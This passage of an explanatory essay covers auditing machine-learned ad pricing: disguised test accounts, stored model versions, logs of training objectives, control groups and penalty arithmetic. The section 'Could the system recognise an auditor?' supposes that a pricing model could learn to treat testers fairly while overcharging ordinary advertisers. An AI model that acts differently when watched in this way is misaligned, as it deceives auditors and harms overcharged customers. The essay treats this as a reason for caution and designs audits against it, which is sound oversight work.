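An audit of prices needs test users and test advertisers, and the advertisers have to spend real money. At OpenAI's suggested starting bids of $3 to $5, a thousand clicks could cost as much as $5,000. The clicks would have to come from ordinary users, because automated clicks would distort the results and might not count as valid.

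### Could the system recognise an auditor?

OpenX alleges that Google's staff adjusted Reserve Price Optimization to pass DV360's test. A learning system might adapt in the same way without being instructed to.

Suppose the correct price of a click is $5 and the operator could charge $6. An ordinary advertiser would keep buying 10,000 clicks a year, so overcharging it would raise the operator's revenue from $50,000 to $60,000. An advertiser that runs regular tests would notice after 1,000 clicks and leave, so overcharging it would bring in only $6,000. A model trained to maximise yearly revenue does best by charging the tester $5 and everyone else $6. The model can learn to do this without identifying auditors if it learns that customers who vary their bids at random tend to leave when prices rise.

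The tester would then accurately report that it had paid the correct price. This argument rests on incentives and one allegation about human engineers, so it is a reason for caution, not evidence that ad systems behave this way.

Test accounts should therefore look and act like ordinary customers, with normal budgets, websites and payment methods. That conflicts with the bid experiments described earlier, because few ordinary advertisers change their bids at random. Auditors could instead recruit real advertisers, leave their campaigns alone and collect their records. They would lose some statistical power, but they would see the prices charged to accounts that don't behave like tests.

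### What could an auditor of a learning system demand?

A great advantage of a trained model for auditors is that its owner can save it and run it again. *Just Ask for a Table* reproduced a central result for GPT-3.5, an old model, to within four percentage points. Nobody can rerun the 2013 display market to see what publishers would have earned without Bernanke.

*Stored versions* would let an auditor take a sample of past auctions, run them through two versions of the pricing model, and calculate

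price effect = (average price under new version − average price under old version) ÷ average price under old version

The replay prices the same impressions under both versions, so holidays and rivals' promotions cannot explain the difference. But it leaves out how advertisers would have changed their bids, so it measures only the immediate effect. It may also involve private conversations, which an auditor would have to examine on the operator's premises or in a protected system.

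The replication uncovered three silent faults in how the experiments ran that the original paper's description had not ruled out. An operator should therefore keep the prompts (the instructions given to a language model), settings, surrounding code and raw results as well as the model file.

*A log of training objectives* would record what the engineers rewarded, such as revenue, sales or users' satisfaction, and how much weight each received. It must also cover how they chose between finished versions. In the example of the 20 versions, the engineers might not reward revenue in training at all, because the increase comes from launching the version that earned the most each month. The log would partly replace the emails that lawyers found in Google's files, though an operator that knows the log will be read may write it more carefully than an email.

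*A control group* would keep a small share of auctions on an old version for a year or more. On an exchange with a billion auctions a day, a 1% control group would contain 10 million of them. If the auctions are independent, the group's daily average price would be accurate to about 0.12%, even if the standard deviation of individual prices is twice their average. The operator or a monitor could then detect a 1% price difference within a day, whereas the advertiser in the earlier example needed 251 days of data before and after a 5% rise to detect it.

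The comparison becomes less reliable over time because the old version may handle new products badly. The two groups also share advertisers' budgets, which can bias the comparison, as in the bid experiments. Keeping whole groups of advertisers or regions on the old version would reduce this bias but leave fewer independent comparisons.

*Per-transaction records* would give each advertiser the bid the operator's software entered, the price, the scores that determined it and the version in use. The hotel chain could then see that its relevance score had fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. It would still need the stored versions to find out whether its ad had become less relevant or the new model was underrating it.

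*Tests from unmarked accounts* would check whether the records match the service ordinary customers get. For each requirement, the table separates evidence from analogy.

| Requirement | What rests on evidence | What rests on analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Stored versions | Researchers have rerun language models and reproduced earlier results | That replays would work as well for auctions with changing bids |
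| Log of training objectives | Internal documents revealed Google's motives for several changes | That a log would be as candid as those documents |
| Control groups on old versions | Google measured the effects of search price increases with experiments | That a year-long control would stay comparable |
| Per-transaction records | Google says its varying fees evened out over each billing period, so totals would have hidden them | That advertisers could make sense of learned scores |
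| Tests from unmarked accounts | Six accounts revealed large differences in TikTok's ads | That similar tests would reveal differences in price |

### Audits and penalties

Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Auctions*, propose a different kind of audit, in which the auctioneer inspects the bidders. Their concern is ads that harm people outside the sale, such as misleading medical claims. A bidder that takes part gains

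value of the ads it wins − price − expected penalty for harm

Because the penalty depends on the harm and not on the bid, bidders who stay in an otherwise truthful auction still bid their true value, while those whose ads do the most harm drop out. In a simulation based on posts from the social network X, the researchers estimated that auditing political ads on one large platform would bring benefits of $1 million to $10 million a month, though they call the estimate illustrative. Their model relies on the auctioneer to carry out the audits and aim for the public good, so it doesn't protect bidders from a dishonest auctioneer.

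Its arithmetic is still useful for auditing operators. To impose a given expected penalty through random checks, Parker and colleagues set

penalty if audited = expected penalty ÷ probability of an audit

Suppose a monitor can examine 5% of an operator's changes and recognises any breach among them. The penalty would have to be $4.6 billion to offset the $230 million that Google projected from its Bernanke programme in 2013. If a permanent control group gave the monitor a 90% chance of finding the programme, a penalty of about $256 million would be enough.
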